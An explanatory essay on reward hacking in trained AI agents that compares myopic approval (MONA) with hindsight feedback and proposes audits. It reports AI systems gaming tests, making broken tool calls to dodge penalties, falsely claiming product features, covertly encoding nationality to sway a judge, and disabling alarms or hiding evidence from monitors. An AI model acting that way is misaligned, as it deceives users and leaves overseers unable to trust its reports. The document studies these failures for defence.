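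These results are good evidence that stopping later reward from reaching earlier actions removes the incentive to hack, but they come from tasks designed to reward hacking. In the programming task, the researchers also told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. The language-model tasks had two steps, making them much shorter than a 200-step agent episode.

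### Hacks that fit in one step

MONA doesn't help if the whole hack fits in a single step. In the programming task, the model sometimes wrote code that checked for each test's input and returned the expected answer. With a penalty on long code, this no longer increased the model's reward.

Such hacks have reached real users too. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which its coding model made an invalid tool call. The model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so it avoided the negative reward. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking needless questions. Cursor argues that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, and that each attempted hack works like a bug report. The argument is plausible for a broken tool call, but a user who reacts within an hour won't notice a slow memory leak.

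Longer conversations don't prevent one-step hacks. In the multi-turn experiment in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a reward model scored each reply. Its scores kept rising during training, while results on a separate evaluation rose and then fell. The model being trained had learned some of the same tricks as in single-turn training, such as asking several questions in one reply.

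### The case for waiting

An overseer who judges immediately has to guess the consequences, and the agent can influence that guess. In *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the evaluator learns the outcome before judging.

In the main task, a model acted as a shopping assistant. The customer needed a product with a certain feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and only the assistant could see which of three products had it. A larger language model played the customer, chose whether to buy, and compared pairs of conversations to provide 10,000 training examples. It judged the conversations right after they ended in the standard version, but in the hindsight version it was first told whether the purchase met the requirement.

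With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the true value to the customer fell below zero. The assistant had learned to claim features that the products lacked. With hindsight, both measures rose. Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the two trained assistants:

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
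| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so nobody could tell from them which assistant was misleading people. The study is strong evidence for waiting when the outcome is easy to check, though the training feedback came from a model and the conversations were short. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer processes, with causes that are hard to separate, may need more adaptive simulation.

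### Why hindsight can bring the hack back

Farquhar and colleagues warn against basing approval on what actually happens after a step. On the loan task, they had a frozen copy of the model make the decision from each summary and used the result as approval for the summary. The model being trained learned to signal nationality through the summary's tone, and the frozen copy responded to the signal. Credit from reruns has the same weakness if the judge of the reruns can be misled.

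An accurate forecast is no safer, because it can lead the overseer to approve a hack without understanding it. If the overseer asked a prediction market how well a loan summary would score, for example, traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly forecast a high reward. Farquhar and colleagues therefore usually prefer an overseer who personally predicts how useful the step will be. Asking how the overseer would finish the task is safer still, although it rules out plans that the overseer could recognize as good but not carry out.

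The two papers conflict less than they seem to. The shopping assistant's statements could not change a television's resolution, and its hack was a false claim, which Farquhar and colleagues class as a single-step problem. In the loan task, the outcome itself rewarded using nationality, so knowing more about the outcome made the approval worse.

Both situations can arise with the memory test. If the maintainers wait a week and revert every change that leaks, none of the short-test changes survive, while 40% of the long-test ones do. Equal credit then gives the short test 0.40 less than the long one, and mentioning it gets no credit. But if the agent can also switch off the memory alarm at turn 120, the maintainers may see no problem after a week, and the same long credit reinforces both running the short test and disabling the alarm. A late verdict is therefore safe to send far back only if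 the agent couldn't alter the evidence behind it.

### What short credit costs

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA will earn less measured reward than ordinary training, almost by definition. They doubt that it could have found AlphaGo's move 37, since that move surprised human experts. But they argue that measured reward is a poor guide when the measure is flawed, and they report that their MONA model did better on the held-out programming tests.

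They also prove that MONA can do more than imitate an expert. If approval equals the expected future reward under the expert's policy, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert. If it equals the expected future reward under the best possible policy, the agent's policy is optimal. However, both proofs define success as the environment's reward. When a verdict can be gamed, the policy with the highest reward may be the one that games it, and approval calculated from that policy would favour the short test. Short credit therefore need not make an agent weak, but the proofs don't establish that one overseer can provide both full performance and safety.

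A compromise is to let reward travel back at most a fixed number of steps. In Camera Dropbox, a longer horizon made hacking more likely but helped the agent cope with the overseer's poor foresight. The effect can be abrupt. In a small example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent earns 91 when trained to look one step ahead and −91 when trained to look two steps ahead.

Heath tested MONA with a learned overseer, using simple classifiers to predict intended and hacked behaviour. The best run had no hacking, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. As Heath notes, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to hack, so the result doesn't show whether learned approval is safe. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of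 its safety plans, also accepts that short-sighted training reduces performance and that a very capable agent could still exploit approval.

Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the agents of 2025, except where even rare disguised failures would be unacceptable. They recommended better monitoring first. Tests from 2026 make the problem look more pressing:

- *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and judges found reward hacking in 57.1% of runs by seven leading agents. Prompts that stressed valid results lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points.
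- Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found rates from 0% to 13.9% across 13 models on tasks that required several tool calls.
- *SWE-Marathon* (2026) describes attempted hacks in very long coding tasks, several of which took more than 30 steps. Attempts occurred in 15 of the 20 tasks audited, but none earned a reward.

The rates depend on how tempting the researchers made the shortcuts. These tests show that agents hack over many steps, but they don't show that MONA would prevent it, because none of them compared agents trained with long and short credit.

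### Which decisions to judge when

A trainer can combine the two approaches within one episode. The trainer first lists the evidence the reviewer will see, such as test results, the description and memory graphs, and then the kinds of turn that can change that evidence. Those turns should get no credit from the verdict.

| Decision | When to judge it | How to use the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Writing or deleting a test, or changing a log or an alarm | On the spot, before anyone knows the result | Train that turn on approval alone |
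| Describing the work to the reviewer | On the spot, by comparing the description with the log | Train that turn on approval alone |
| An action that no one can undo, such as deleting data | Before it runs | Block it if necessary, and train that turn on approval alone |
| A design choice whose effects appear only in use, such as the cache | Late, from evidence the agent couldn't alter | Train with long credit |
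| A random sample of finished changes | Late, with a closer inspection than usual | Audit only |

If the overseer is asked "Would this test expose a leak if there were one?", they give their own judgement of the step. Asking "Will the reviewer accept this?" would instead get a forecast of the verdict, which would favour the short test. If a model answers for the overseer, a person should check some of its answers, because the agent could learn to game the model within a single turn.

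The list of turns will be incomplete. An agent might, for example, choose a storage format that the monitoring tool can't read, and no one would think of that as tampering with evidence. Audits can find such cases. The trainer should pick accepted changes at random after the episodes end and have someone inspect the running system instead of relying on the agent's description. For a 95% chance of auditing at least one misleading change, the trainer needs 29 audits if one accepted change in ten is misleading, and 149 if one in fifty is.

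Audit results should stay out of the credit, the baseline and any reward model. Suppose half of all training runs produce an honest agent, and the audit passes 90% of honest agents and 30% of misleading ones. An agent that passes then has a 75% chance of being honest. That figure still holds if the trainer discards every agent that fails and starts an independent run. But if the trainer uses audit results as a training signal until every agent passes, a pass is no longer evidence that an agent is honest.

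After a failed audit, the trainer can add to the list the kind of turn that caused the failure, rewrite the overseer's question, and retrain from a version from before the problem appeared. The outcome still influences training, but only through a rule that a person can read and reject. The next audit needs a fresh sample.

A small project may do best to use all its late verdicts for auditing, even though this leaves none for training. With only 30 verdicts, most of a training update would be noise, while 30 audits would probably reveal a problem that affects one change in ten.
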